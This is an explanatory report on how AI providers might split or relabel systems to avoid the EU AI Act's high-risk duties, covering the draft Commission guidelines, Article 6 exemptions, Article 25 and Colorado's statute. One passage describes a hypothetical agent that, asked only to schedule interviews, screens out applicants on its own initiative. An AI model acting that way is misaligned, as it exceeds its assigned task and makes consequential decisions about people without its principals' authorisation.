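# Splitting and relabelling AI systems to avoid high-risk rules, and what environmental review teaches about stopping it

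## How AI laws sort systems into risk tiers

Several governments now regulate artificial intelligence (AI) by sorting systems or models into risk tiers, legal categories whose members share one set of duties. The highest tiers carry the strictest duties. The maker of a hiring tool may have to test it, document it and monitor it for as long as customers use it, while the maker of a spam filter has almost no duties. A developer whose product sits near the line between two tiers therefore has a reason to get it into the lower one. The developer can do this by making the product safer. It can also divide the system into parts, describe its use differently, or keep a model just under a numerical limit, all of which may leave the risk unchanged.

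The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, is the main example. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The top level consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. The second level is high-risk AI systems, which providers may sell only if they meet the Act's heaviest duties. Systems at the third level are subject only to transparency rules, such as the requirement that a chatbot let people know they are dealing with a machine. The Act places almost no requirements on the rest.

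According to the Act's preamble, this structure is meant to fit the rules to "the intensity and scope of the risks" that AI systems can generate (European Commission, *Recital 26*). A single set of duties would be either too weak for software that screens asylum claims or far too heavy for software that sorts holiday photos. A fixed list also lets a company work out its duties before it builds anything. But a list of uses only approximates risk. Two listed systems can differ greatly in the harm they do, and the list misses dangerous uses that nobody thought to include. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that parts of the Act are not truly risk-based.

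### The two routes to high-risk status

Article 6 of the Act, on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, sets out two ways a system can be classed as high-risk, one through product safety law and the other through a list of sensitive uses.

Under the product route, Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of the EU product laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. The product must also need a third-party conformity assessment, a check by an outside body, before sale. *High-risk AI systems*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, includes laws on toys, radio equipment and medical devices among its examples of Annex I laws.

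EU legislators narrowed this route in July 2026 with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). A part is now a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. AI that serves only convenience, performance optimisation or non-safety quality control does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety, according to the legal text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A provider therefore cannot avoid the classification just by stating a different purpose for a part that could hurt someone if it fails. The same law largely removed machinery from the Act and requires the Commission to write matching requirements into the EU's machinery regulation,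 to apply by 2 August 2028.

The other route, Article 6(2), covers stand-alone systems. It refers to a list, which the Future of Life Institute's *Annex III* reproduces, of uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

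A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if it has one of the specific uses on the list, and the distinctions between similar uses can be narrow. The list includes software that scores the creditworthiness of individuals but not software that detects financial fraud. It also leaves out software that rates only companies, even where the owner personally backs the loan, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The list is exhaustive, and only a formal amendment can add to it.

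### The duties and when they begin

Most of the duties fall on the provider. *Article 3*, from the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the Act, defines the provider as the person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. The deployer is the person or body that uses the system under its own authority, except for personal use. A company that builds a CV-screening tool is the provider, and an employer that screens applicants with it is the deployer. An employer that builds and uses its own tool is both.

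A provider of a high-risk system must run a risk-management process, use training and test data that meet quality criteria, and write technical documentation that lets an authority judge compliance. It must keep records, design the system so that people can oversee it, and reach suitable levels of accuracy and cybersecurity. It also needs a quality-management system and a plan for monitoring the product after sale. Deployers have lighter duties, though some must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using the system. The system must undergo a conformity assessment against these requirements before sale. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones currently involve an outside body in this assessment. Providers of hiring, credit or benefits software assess their own systems.

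The high-risk rules do not bind anyone yet. The European Union's amending regulation moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, because technical standards and national authorities were late. The standards are still late. *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing from European Parliament Research, reports that the standards bodies had published only one by October 2026, on quality management.

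Article 6 is among the postponed provisions, so no provider has yet had to classify a system with legal effect, and no authority can have penalised a wrong classification. Any evidence of avoidance under the EU's high-risk rules is therefore limited to companies' preparations, meaning what they design, write or say they would do.

A system placed on the EU market before the high-risk duties start to apply to it is exempt from them until its provider significantly changes the design. If one unit is sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are exempt on the same terms. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Providers therefore have some reason to launch early and later to present a large redesign as a series of small updates.

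### What counts as one system, and what it is for

Anyone placing a system in a tier must first know where the system ends. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat this definition as the threshold for the whole Act, which does not cover software that falls outside it. The definition helps distinguish AI from other software, but it does not establish how many AI systems a product contains. A hiring product might contain one model that extracts text from CVs, another that scores the candidates and another that drafts the rejection letters. Each model arguably fits the definition, and so does the product as a whole.

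The European Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, fill this gap with a test based on function. Several AI systems count as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. A component is not part of that system if it is "genuinely separable", goes into service independently and does not contribute to a high-risk purpose. Under this test, the scoring model and the text extractor that feeds it would probably count as one system. There is a stronger case for treating the letter-drafting model as separate.

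This is guidance, not law, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission missed the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for issuing guidelines. *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the specialist newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gave the end of 2026 as the target for a final version.

The system's intended purpose matters just as much. This legal term means the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and statements, and technical documents. A use outside that purpose, even a predictable one, is "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and does not by itself put a system on the Annex III list. The provider must settle the purpose before the product reaches the market, whether or not any customer has used it. According to the draft, adding a human reviewer at the end of the process does not take a system out of the high-risk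 tier, because its purpose stays the same. Human oversight is itself one of the duties of that tier.

A company could avoid the high-risk tier by changing how it describes its system. The European Commission's draft partly addresses this. If a provider presents a system as good for almost anything, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, the system counts as high-risk. Forbidding those uses in the terms of service does not help if the examples and marketing promote them. Still, the test relies entirely on documents that the provider wrote.

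The provider classifies its own system. No authority has to approve the classification first, though national market surveillance authorities supervise it afterwards. A provider must document its reasoning and register the system if it relies on the Article 6(3) exemption, which removes a listed use from the high-risk tier when the system does only a minor task. Article 6 requires neither step if the provider concludes that its system was never on the list.

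A deployer or distributor that later gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. The original provider must then supply documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody was to turn its product into a high-risk system. This exception is fair to a supplier whose customer ignores its instructions, but it also gives every supplier a reason to state that restriction.

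### Tiers set by a number

Other tiers depend on a quantity. The AI Act also sets a compute threshold for general-purpose models, the large models on which many different products run. If a model's training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations a computer performs, the Act presumes that the model has the most advanced capabilities and so belongs in a stricter tier.

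Tiers based on a number are easier to check than tiers based on use and leave less to argue about, but the number is only loosely linked to harm. A small model can reject job applicants unfairly, and a huge one may only summarise meetings. Use is more closely linked to harm, but classifying a system by use depends on how that use is described, so two honest lawyers can disagree about it. Developers would probably respond to number-based tiers by adjusting or recounting the quantity, and to use-based tiers by changing what counts as the product or rewording its purpose.

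Schemes outside the EU vary. Colorado repealed its "high-risk" law before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the replacement, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. It applies from 1 January 2027, a date *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave in late November. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has already asked the state to narrow a draft rule on when it will presume material influence, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, sorts systems by both use and compute, with duties for "high-impact" AI in listed fields and safety duties for models above a compute threshold.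 The United States has no federal law that sorts AI into tiers, only proposals in Congress.

### Avoidance, evasion and ordinary design

Economists call the edge of such a tier a notch, a point where a small increase in size or scope brings a sudden jump in costs or duties. Suppose a firm sells software that stores and searches job applications. A new feature that scores the candidates would bring in €150,000 a year, but it would also put the product on the Annex III list, which would cost the firm €200,000 a year. The firm will drop the feature or look for a way to sell it without the duties. If the duties grew gradually with the software's influence on hiring, the firm would have no special reason to stop at that point.

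Splitting means dividing one AI system across components, companies or time so that each part falls in a lower tier. For example, the firm might sell the scoring feature through a sister company as a general text-comparison service. Relabelling means describing a use so that it falls in a lower tier while the system does much the same thing. To do this, the firm would keep the feature in the product and call it a search aid.

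The product alone may not show whether either is wrong. Evasion is unlawful because the firm breaks a duty that applies to it, usually by hiding or misstating something. For example, its documents might describe a search aid while its sales staff demonstrate a ranking of candidates. Avoidance is lawful because the firm has arranged its product so that the duty really does not apply, even though escaping the duty was its reason for doing so. Legislators hope for some avoidance. If a firm stops scoring people because the rules are heavy, the risk from that scoring is gone. Avoidance is a problem when it leaves the risk in place.

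Most AI systems are divided for reasons unrelated to avoiding the rules. Engineers build software in modules because they can test a small part more easily, replace it without touching the rest, reuse it elsewhere or buy it from a specialist. The EU AI Act accounts for such supply chains by requiring written agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and most suppliers of its parts. A text extractor used in a dozen unrelated products is clearly a separate component. Division alone is therefore not evidence of avoidance. Suspicion requires further evidence, such as a division that appeared only when the legal duties did, or parts that nobody buys or runs separately.

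The same problem arose in environmental law decades earlier. Environmental review is the legally required study of a project's environmental effects before an authority approves it. Small projects often escape the full study, so developers of roads, housing and pipelines have long had a reason to present one large project as several small ones.

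## Dividing one AI system into parts that each look low-risk

A developer can divide software much as it can divide a road or a pipeline, and under the EU AI Act it could do so to qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption. The exemption exists because some software used in sensitive fields has little effect on people. An interview scheduler, for example, is used in hiring, which is on the Annex III list, but it does not choose who gets the job. If a provider can split a hiring tool into parts as minor as the scheduler, each part may avoid the high-risk tier even though the whole tool still determines who gets an interview.

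### What the exemption covers

A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", in the words of the legal text from the European Commission. The provider must intend the system to do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete
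- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- perform a task that prepares for an assessment on the Annex III list

A provider needs to meet only one of the conditions. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, it does not also have to prove that the remaining risk is low. But the Commission says the exemption should be read narrowly, because it is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also reads every condition in light of the words about material influence, and most of its examples depend on whether the system has such influence.

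One exemption covers narrow procedural tasks. Visa software can scan each file, convert it to text, put the documents into fixed folders and mark exact duplicates and still be exempt. It loses the exemption if it labels documents as more or less useful, hides some of them or comments on the applicant's credibility. Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for is also exempt, provided it does not assess the children.

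A quality check that flags contradictions in an official's finished decision improves a completed activity, but one that produces a substantially different decision does not. The Commission notes that legislators chose the word "improve" rather than "review", and says the improvement should not change the rights or economic position of the person concerned.

The condition on patterns gives software a larger role. The software may compare a benefits officer's completed eligibility checks with earlier ones and report the discrepancies, and a person may then change the result. It must not work out criteria from the old decisions and use them to propose a new outcome. For a proper review, the reviewer has to go back to the evidence behind the original assessment, not just glance at the reported discrepancy.

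Preparatory tasks include indexing, searching and linking files. A tool that finds the legal provisions and internal guidelines relevant to a benefits claim is preparatory, while a tool that recommends what to do with the claim is part of the assessment. A preparatory task has to come before the assessment starts, but a narrow procedural task can also happen during it.

None of the four conditions exempts a system that profiles people. The Act uses the definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their reliability, behaviour or performance at work. Customs software that scores the risk of a shipment does not profile people, because it evaluates goods. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling either. The Commission's hiring examples show that a small difference can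 make a tool high-risk. A tool that looks for bias in anonymised records of past hiring decisions is exempt, but a tool that looks for inconsistencies and also evaluates the individual recruiters is high-risk. For hiring software, this exclusion probably matters more than all four conditions, because most such software is meant to evaluate people.

### A hiring tool in five parts

Suppose a firm sells employers a tool with five AI components. The table gives the likely classification of each component under the Commission's draft, first as a separate product and then as part of the complete tool.

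| Part | What it does | Alone | Inside the complete tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV parser | Copies jobs, degrees and dates from CVs into a searchable database | Exempt | Part of a high-risk system |
| Duplicate checker | Marks applications that arrived twice | Exempt | Depends on whether the ranker uses the marks |
| Summariser | Writes a paragraph about each candidate | Depends on the content | Part of a high-risk system |
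| Ranker | Scores candidates against the job description and puts them in order | High-risk | Part of a high-risk system |
| Scheduler | Offers interview times to the people a recruiter has picked | Exempt | Probably still exempt |

The parser and the scheduler match examples in the European Commission's draft almost exactly. The draft describes its CV organiser as a narrow procedural task but cites the provision on preparatory tasks. The result is the same under either provision. The Act's preamble gives duplicate detection as an example. The checker should only mark duplicates, because the Commission's visa example rules out software that hides or filters documents, and deleting the wrong file would end someone's application.

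The ranker is plainly high-risk. The draft's list of high-risk hiring systems includes one that gives recruiters "top 5 candidates" lists they are free to override. Such a ranker would usually also profile candidates, which rules out the exemption regardless of the provider's other arguments.

The summariser is the hardest part to classify, and the draft has no example of one. Software that displays an unaltered employment history may fall outside the listed use altogether, while software that writes competence profiles on which shortlisting depends falls within it. A summariser could fall on either side. "Six years as a nurse, two of them in paediatrics" restates the CV, but "Solid clinical experience but changes jobs often" is a judgement about the person, and arguably profiling. Even a neutral summary leaves things out, and a recruiter with 400 applications may read nothing else. The firm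 could move the summariser from one tier to the other by changing a line in its prompt, and a customer might never notice.

### The combined-system rule

Paragraph 75 of the Commission's draft treats several AI systems as one if together they materially influence a decision about an individual. The stated aim is to prevent circumvention by design, so "split architectures are assessed as a whole." Modules that would be exempt on their own lose the exemption if the overall configuration influences key aspects of a decision in a listed use. Likewise, under paragraph 90, a part that performs a narrow procedural task, or meets any other condition for exemption, is still high-risk if it belongs to such a combination.

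The influence does not have to be decisive. Under the Act's preamble, a system is harmless in this respect only if it has no impact on the substance, and so the outcome, of a decision. According to the draft, a system used in hiring need only appreciably influence the process, for example by laying out a shortlist or prioritising some applicants.

The complete five-part tool clearly meets this test. The parser supplies the data that the ranker scores, so if the parser misses a degree, the candidate will drop down the list. The summariser shapes how the recruiter sees the people near the top. But the ranker is high-risk by itself, so the firm would face the high-risk duties even without this rule. Here the rule widens what the firm has to test and document.

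The rule matters more when no single part is high-risk. Suppose the firm replaces the ranker with a module that checks professional licences against an official register and returns only "confirmed" or "not confirmed". The draft treats this module as exempt. The search page now lists candidates with a confirmed licence first, sorted by years of experience, which the parser already extracts. Every module does clerical work, but the recruiter still gets a shortlist. Paragraph 75 would probably catch this arrangement. The firm's best argument is that a recruiter could sort a spreadsheet by the same two columns, and the draft does not make clear how much that argument would help.

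Paragraph 76 limits the rule by excluding independent components that have no part in a high-risk purpose. It also lets a procedural or preparatory function linked to a high-risk system keep its exemption if it is "genuinely separable" and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. The scheduler should pass because it acts after the recruiter has chosen and sends nothing back. The parser fails because it only structures data for the ranker. The duplicate checker passes if it only alerts the recruiter, but probably fails if the ranker skips the files it marks.

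The draft does not define "genuinely separable". American environmental law has a comparable test called independent utility, which is whether one part of a project would be worth building without the others. Most software modules would easily pass a test like this. Vendors already sell CV parsers, summarisers and schedulers as separate products. In practice, enforcement will have to rely mainly on the requirement that a part must not feed influential outputs.

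The rule may affect tools that are harmless on their own. A parser that one customer uses to fill a database becomes part of a high-risk system when another customer connects it to a ranker. ACT's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), the response of a trade association for small app developers, warned of "over-classification of components supplied by small developers", though it was discussing AI in regulated products. The worry is reasonable, but the heaviest duties fall on whoever provides the combined system, and the parser's vendor does not become the provider of a hiring tool just because a customer used its product in one. The vendor does have to agree in writing what information and technical access it will give, which is a real burden for a small company but much less demanding than a conformity assessment. The parser's mistakes also affect the ranking, so an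 assessment that left it out would miss one way the tool can fail.

Over-capture is a bigger problem in the wording on agents, AI systems that plan and carry out chains of actions using other software. Under paragraph 75, linked actions count as one high-risk system only if they serve an intended high-risk purpose together. Paragraph 90 has no such limit and, read literally, removes the exemption from any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". A calendar module that books job interviews would lose its exemption just because an office agent uses it. The drafters probably intended the narrower reading, since paragraph 90 refers back to paragraph 72, which deals with a different subject, and they seem to have meant paragraph 75. The final version should correct both the reference and the wording.

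Agents can also slip through the rule. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, describes a general-purpose agent connected to a company's internal systems. It might take steps that contribute to a high-risk purpose although nobody deployed it for that. A manager could ask such an agent to set up interviews for a sales job, and the agent could read the CVs and drop the weaker ones on its own initiative. The combined-system rule depends on an intended purpose, and here there may not be one. The provider could still be caught by the draft's separate treatment of products marketed as good for almost anything. If it has consistently excluded hiring from its materials, responsibility is much harder to place. (CERRE's series had support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, and the cases in the paper are stylised scenarios,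 not reports of what companies have done.)

### How much weight the draft carries

Article 6(3) refers to "an AI system" and does not mention combinations or split architectures. The combined-system rule comes only from the Commission's non-binding guidelines. A provider could argue in court that each of its modules is an AI system, that each meets a condition, and that the law requires nothing more. The Commission could reasonably reply, based on the Article's text, that a module that feeds a ranking materially influences the outcome, wherever the provider draws the boundary. That reply is strongest for the parser and weaker for modules that have an effect only in combination, where the rule is most needed.

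Practitioners seem to expect the draft to matter anyway. Horion, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, thinks it effectively closes off "fragmentation or artificial segmentation". In its guide *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, the compliance vendor Secure Privacy expects market surveillance authorities to start from the Commission's reading, so a provider who departs from it will need to document its reasons. That is probably right for most companies, but a firm with a lot of money at stake may still prefer to test the Commission's reading in court.

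Paragraphs 75, 76 and 90 may also change or be dropped before the guidelines are final. The same guide reports that the Commission extended its consultation from 23 June to 23 July 2026. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December, and its page for the guidelines presents only the May draft. Respondents have asked for different changes. ACT wants classification to follow the provider's stated purpose, whatever the underlying model could do in theory. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance* reports that the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, warned that several of the draft's examples could lead to inconsistent application.

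### Splitting between companies

Vendors cannot avoid the Annex III uses that concern only public authorities by selling to private contractors that do the authorities' work, because the list covers systems used by authorities "or on their behalf". Under paragraphs 79 to 81 of the European Commission's draft, a contractor acts on an authority's behalf when the authority has delegated an activity to it or asked for its help in specific cases. A company acting on its own account does not, even if the law requires it to act. The draft gives the example of an accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering, which does not make its software a law enforcement system.

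This wording does not need to address hiring tools, and does not, because the hiring entry covers recruitment by anyone. An employer therefore gains nothing by outsourcing recruitment to an agency. The case is harder when several companies each supply part of the software.

Say an employer buys a parser from one vendor, a summariser from a second and access to a general-purpose model from a third. Its IT staff connect them to give recruiters a ranked list of candidates, although none of the vendors sold a ranking tool. Article 25 of the AI Act (reproduced as amended in July 2026 in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*) makes the employer the provider because it has given ordinary software a high-risk purpose. A company also becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies one that stays high-risk.

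Schnurr applies the rule on changed purpose to a company that builds a CV-filtering tool on a general chat system. The company becomes a provider because it has given the system a new purpose, even though it has not altered the model.

Other cases are less clear. Schnurr imagines a company that licenses a chat assistant for all its staff. HR staff still rank candidates themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it for systematic comparisons. If that is enough to change the assistant's purpose, many ordinary employers will become providers of high-risk AI. A university could be in the same position if lecturers used the assistant to write exam questions and model answers, then marked the scripts by hand.

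ACT asked the Commission to confirm that "ordinary configuration, fine-tuning, or contextual deployment" will not unexpectedly turn a deployer into a provider. The request is sensible for configuration, since a recruiter who pastes in one CV and asks for a summary has not really built a hiring system. But a blanket assurance would also cover an employer that fine-tunes a model, or trains it further, on its past hiring decisions, which gives the model a fairly clear hiring purpose. A workable test might be whether the employer set up the evaluation as a standing procedure, for instance with a template that compares every applicant with the job description.

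So a buyer who assembles the parts is responsible for the resulting system, but may struggle to meet the legal requirements. It needs technical documentation and a conformity assessment for models it did not build. The original providers must help, including by disclosing known limitations and failure modes, unless they clearly ruled out high-risk uses. If all three vendors rule out those uses in their terms, the employer has to vouch for components it cannot inspect. It may not realise that it has become a provider.

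Another paragraph of Article 25 might soften this. It requires written agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, and exempts only free and open-source components other than general-purpose models. As worded, a vendor that had ruled out high-risk use could still owe such an agreement if its product ended up in a hiring tool. It is unclear how a vendor could owe an agreement about a use it had forbidden. This uncertainty matters more now that the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has made breaches of both duties finable. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

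The split is harder to excuse when one business arranges it, for example by selling the parser while a sister company sells a "text comparison service". The draft's paragraphs on combined systems do not mention common ownership, so an authority would have to show a combined purpose from the documents. A demonstration or set-up guide that joined the two products would be good evidence, because a system's intended purpose includes what its sales material promotes. If the companies published no such material and left customers to discover that the products could be connected, the rule would be hard to apply. The employer that connected them would then probably be the provider.

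### Splitting over time

Updates raise a similar problem, sometimes when nobody is trying to avoid the rules. Schnurr describes a hospital with four AI systems from four vendors. One estimates each patient's surgical risk. Two others use that estimate, one to advise on anaesthetic doses and one to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The fourth allocates beds. The first vendor recalibrates its model on newer data under a change plan it had declared in advance, and accuracy for elderly patients improves. This is probably a routine update when judged alone. But the ward system's alarms were tuned to the old scores, so that system may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it, and assessing each product separately would miss this.

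A provider that does want to avoid the rules has a more direct opportunity in Article 111(2), the exemption for systems already on the market when the high-risk duties start to apply. For Annex III systems the cut-off is now 2 December 2027, so a ranker first sold in November 2027 can stay on sale without meeting the high-risk requirements until its design changes significantly. (The Commission's draft guidelines still give the old date of 2 August 2026 when they describe this article.)

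The Act's preamble treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. An older ranker never had a conformity assessment, so there is no document setting out what its provider foresaw and no assessed level of compliance for an update to affect. Schnurr notes that general-purpose systems also lack an assessed starting point.

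The ranker's provider might retrain it on recent applications in January 2028, extend it from shop staff to every job in the company in April, replace the underlying model in July and lower the shortlist cut-off in October. Schnurr considers very similar changes to an assessed system and finds it uncertain whether any one of them would be a substantial modification. By contrast, a retailer that starts using its tool on existing employees, feeds in attendance data and adds video analysis has probably made a substantial modification. A provider could make changes on that scale over two years, one release at a time.

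Whether a series of small updates amounts to a significant change depends on which versions an authority compares. A provider may never reach that threshold if the authority compares each release only with the one before, but comparing the current version with the one on sale at the cut-off date would show the whole redesign. Article 111(2) does not expressly settle which comparison to use, but its wording supports the longer one, since the test is whether systems have undergone "significant changes in their designs" as from that date. The European Parliament and Council also explain in the preamble to the July amendments that the exemption lasts "as long as the design of that high-risk AI system remains unchanged". Taken literally, that would end the exemption at the first bug fix, which cannot be the intention when the article itself requires a significant change. The preamble does suggest,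 however, that authorities should compare later versions with the original design.

Systems that enter the market after the cut-off are easier to police, because their conformity assessment provides a fixed point of comparison. But they have their own loophole. Changes to a system that keeps learning after sale do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in that assessment. Schnurr observes that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define these changes. A vague plan that allowed for "improvements to ranking performance" could cover a good deal of later redesign, unless whoever checks the plan insists on specific limits.

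A strict count of updates could also lead providers to put off retraining a biased model or fixing a security flaw if the repair could trigger the full set of duties. Schnurr takes a partial answer from the Commission's Blue Guide to EU product rules. Software updates can count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance, and after a substantial modification the provider need not repeat tests on aspects that have not changed. That helps a company whose product has already been assessed. The provider of an older system would be doing everything for the first time, so it has a much stronger reason to keep its updates below the threshold.

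Systems sold to public authorities must comply by 2030 whether or not anyone has updated them, so their providers cannot avoid the rules by waiting. The Act sets no such deadline for a ranker sold only to private employers.

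## Describing a high-risk use as something else

A provider can also keep its product whole and change only the description. This is possible because the EU AI Act classifies most systems by their intended purpose, which the provider defines. Legislators had good reasons for this choice. The provider has to classify its system before the first sale, when there is no record of how customers use it. The software alone is often not enough to classify a system, since the same language model can write a speech or rank job applicants. It would also be unfair to impose duties on a company because one customer used its product for something the company never offered. But relying on intended purpose means that the provider supplies the main evidence about its own duties.

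Nobody knows how often providers will avoid the rules by describing a high-risk use as something else. Neither the EU's high-risk duties nor Colorado's law, the closest American counterpart, applies before 2027, so the evidence consists of legal texts, draft rules and the changes trade groups have requested.

### Terms of service that exclude high-risk uses

The easiest way to relabel a system is to add a sentence to the terms of service, such as "Customers may not use this product to select job candidates." Under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines, such a sentence does not count if the product's examples or marketing promote the use it forbids.

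Paragraph 77 seems to support the opposite reading. It equates a system's intended use with its purpose "as defined by the provider", and a system whose purpose includes no listed use "cannot" be high-risk. A company might take this as permission to avoid the high-risk tier with a well-drafted disclaimer.

The two paragraphs can be reconciled because intended purpose includes sales material, so the provider defines it through everything it tells customers, not just its legal terms. If a firm sells a "document assistant" whose terms forbid recruitment, but its website describes an HR team that used it to find its best candidates in minutes, the product is high-risk. If the firm deletes that example but charges customers per vacancy filled, its contracts still show that the product is for recruitment.

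A provider that says nothing about high-risk uses is a harder case. Paragraph 12 treats a product sold for almost everything as high-risk, particularly where high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. A provider could argue that this wrongly treats foreseeable uses as intended ones, since the Act excludes reasonably foreseeable misuse from the intended purpose. The best reply is that hiring is not a misuse of a product sold for almost everything. That reply fails for a tool that is described narrowly but can do more, such as meeting-notes software that can also compare interview transcripts. Under paragraph 77, that tool would not be high-risk.

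Neither paragraph deals with what a provider learns after the sale. Suppose the document assistant's maker removes every reference to hiring, then learns from usage logs that half its customers use it to rank applicants. Under the draft's wording, the assistant probably stays outside the high-risk tier, and the employers may become its providers under Article 25. In that case, the disclaimer has moved the duties to the companies least able to carry them out. If the maker responds by adding a template for comparing CVs, an authority could treat the template as evidence of a new purpose, but it would have little evidence if the maker kept selling the product unchanged.

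The draft also requires providers to state limits in the product's description, but not to build them into the product. A provider that trains its assistant to refuse to rank candidates is in no better legal position than one that bans ranking in all its documents but lets the assistant do it anyway. This is a weakness because training the assistant to refuse lowers the risk, while a written ban mostly does not.

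The European Parliament and Council took a stricter approach to one of the Act's bans. Their July 2026 amendments prohibit AI that produces realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if the system's purpose is to produce such images, or if its design or capabilities make them "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and it lacks adequate safeguards. The preamble lists usage restrictions, refusal training and content filters as possible safeguards, but they must demonstrably work, so a disclaimer alone would rarely be enough.

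The same test would be hard to apply to the whole Annex III list. It is foreseeable that people will use almost any capable chat assistant to rank CVs, so almost all of them would become high-risk. A narrower version might work. It would require a provider that relies on an exclusion to back it with reasonable technical steps, at least when the provider runs the service itself and can see how customers use it.

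Under Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a chatbot can be exempt from the rules on automated decisions if an acceptable use policy forbids using its output in a consequential decision, such as one about a job or a loan. Even with that policy, the chatbot is not exempt if "a person" markets, configures or intends it for such decisions. That wording appears to include the employer as well as the vendor.

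### Moving just outside the list

A provider can also change the use slightly so that it no longer matches an entry in Annex III. This sometimes lowers the risk and sometimes only changes the wording. The most useful check is to ask what changes for the people the system affects.

Annex III, for example, covers credit scores for natural persons (human beings) but not for companies, and the European Commission's draft treats a tool intended for both as covered. A vendor that withdraws from consumer lending and scores only the balance sheets of limited companies has made a real change, because nobody will lose a personal loan because of its software any more.

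The smallest businesses are harder to classify. Paragraph 73 of the draft counts sole traders and freelancers as natural persons, even in their commercial activity. Yet according to the example directly below it, a system that scores the owner of a small business that is not a legal entity does not evaluate a natural person "when it uses only business or company data". The two passages seem to conflict. A self-employed plumber has no legal existence separate from the business, and one bank account may hold both business income and rent money. A vendor could follow the example by deleting the field for personal income and keeping the account transactions. The score would be nearly the same, and a refusal based on it would hurt the plumber's household just as much.

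The draft leaves out owners who back a loan to their company, on the grounds that the company is the main beneficiary of the credit. This reason does not apply to sole traders, who borrow for themselves. The Commission could fix the problem by limiting the example to businesses that are legally separate from their owners.

The biometrics entry covers remote identification of people by features of their bodies or behaviour, such as their face or the way they walk. A shopping centre that tracks a visitor across cameras by their green coat uses no such feature. This lowers the risk in one respect, because a coat does not reveal a name and the visitor may wear something else next week, so the centre cannot easily build up a history of visits. But for one afternoon, the centre can follow that person about as closely as it could by face.

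The label is also accurate only if the software ignores the body. A model trained on pictures of whole figures may learn to match people by height, build or gait, even if it is marketed as tracking clothing. An authority could test this by sending the same person through twice in different clothes and checking whether the system still recognises them.

### Safety functions sold as convenience

The classification of AI inside regulated products depends largely on whether a part is a safety component, so providers may be tempted to describe a safety function as something else. Under the July 2026 definition from the European Parliament and Council, a part qualifies because of either its intended purpose or the danger its failure would cause. Recital 7 of the amending law adds that the provider determines the intended purpose.

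According to the same recital, the definition was changed because providers could not work out from the earlier version whether their systems qualified, and because it risked covering AI that could not hurt anyone. For example, the software in a lift might learn when office workers go home and send empty cars to the upper floors in advance. An outside body has to check the lift, but this software shortens queues without making anyone less safe. If every AI function in a regulated product carried the full duties, manufacturers would spend money documenting features like this or leave them out.

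A new paragraph 1a in Article 6 excludes AI "solely used" for non-safety functions such as convenience or performance optimisation, and a new paragraph 1b brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. Paragraph 1b is the main protection against relabelling, and Annex III has no equivalent. The word "used" in paragraph 1a also helps, because a part that customers rely on for safety is not solely used for convenience, even if the provider sold it that way.

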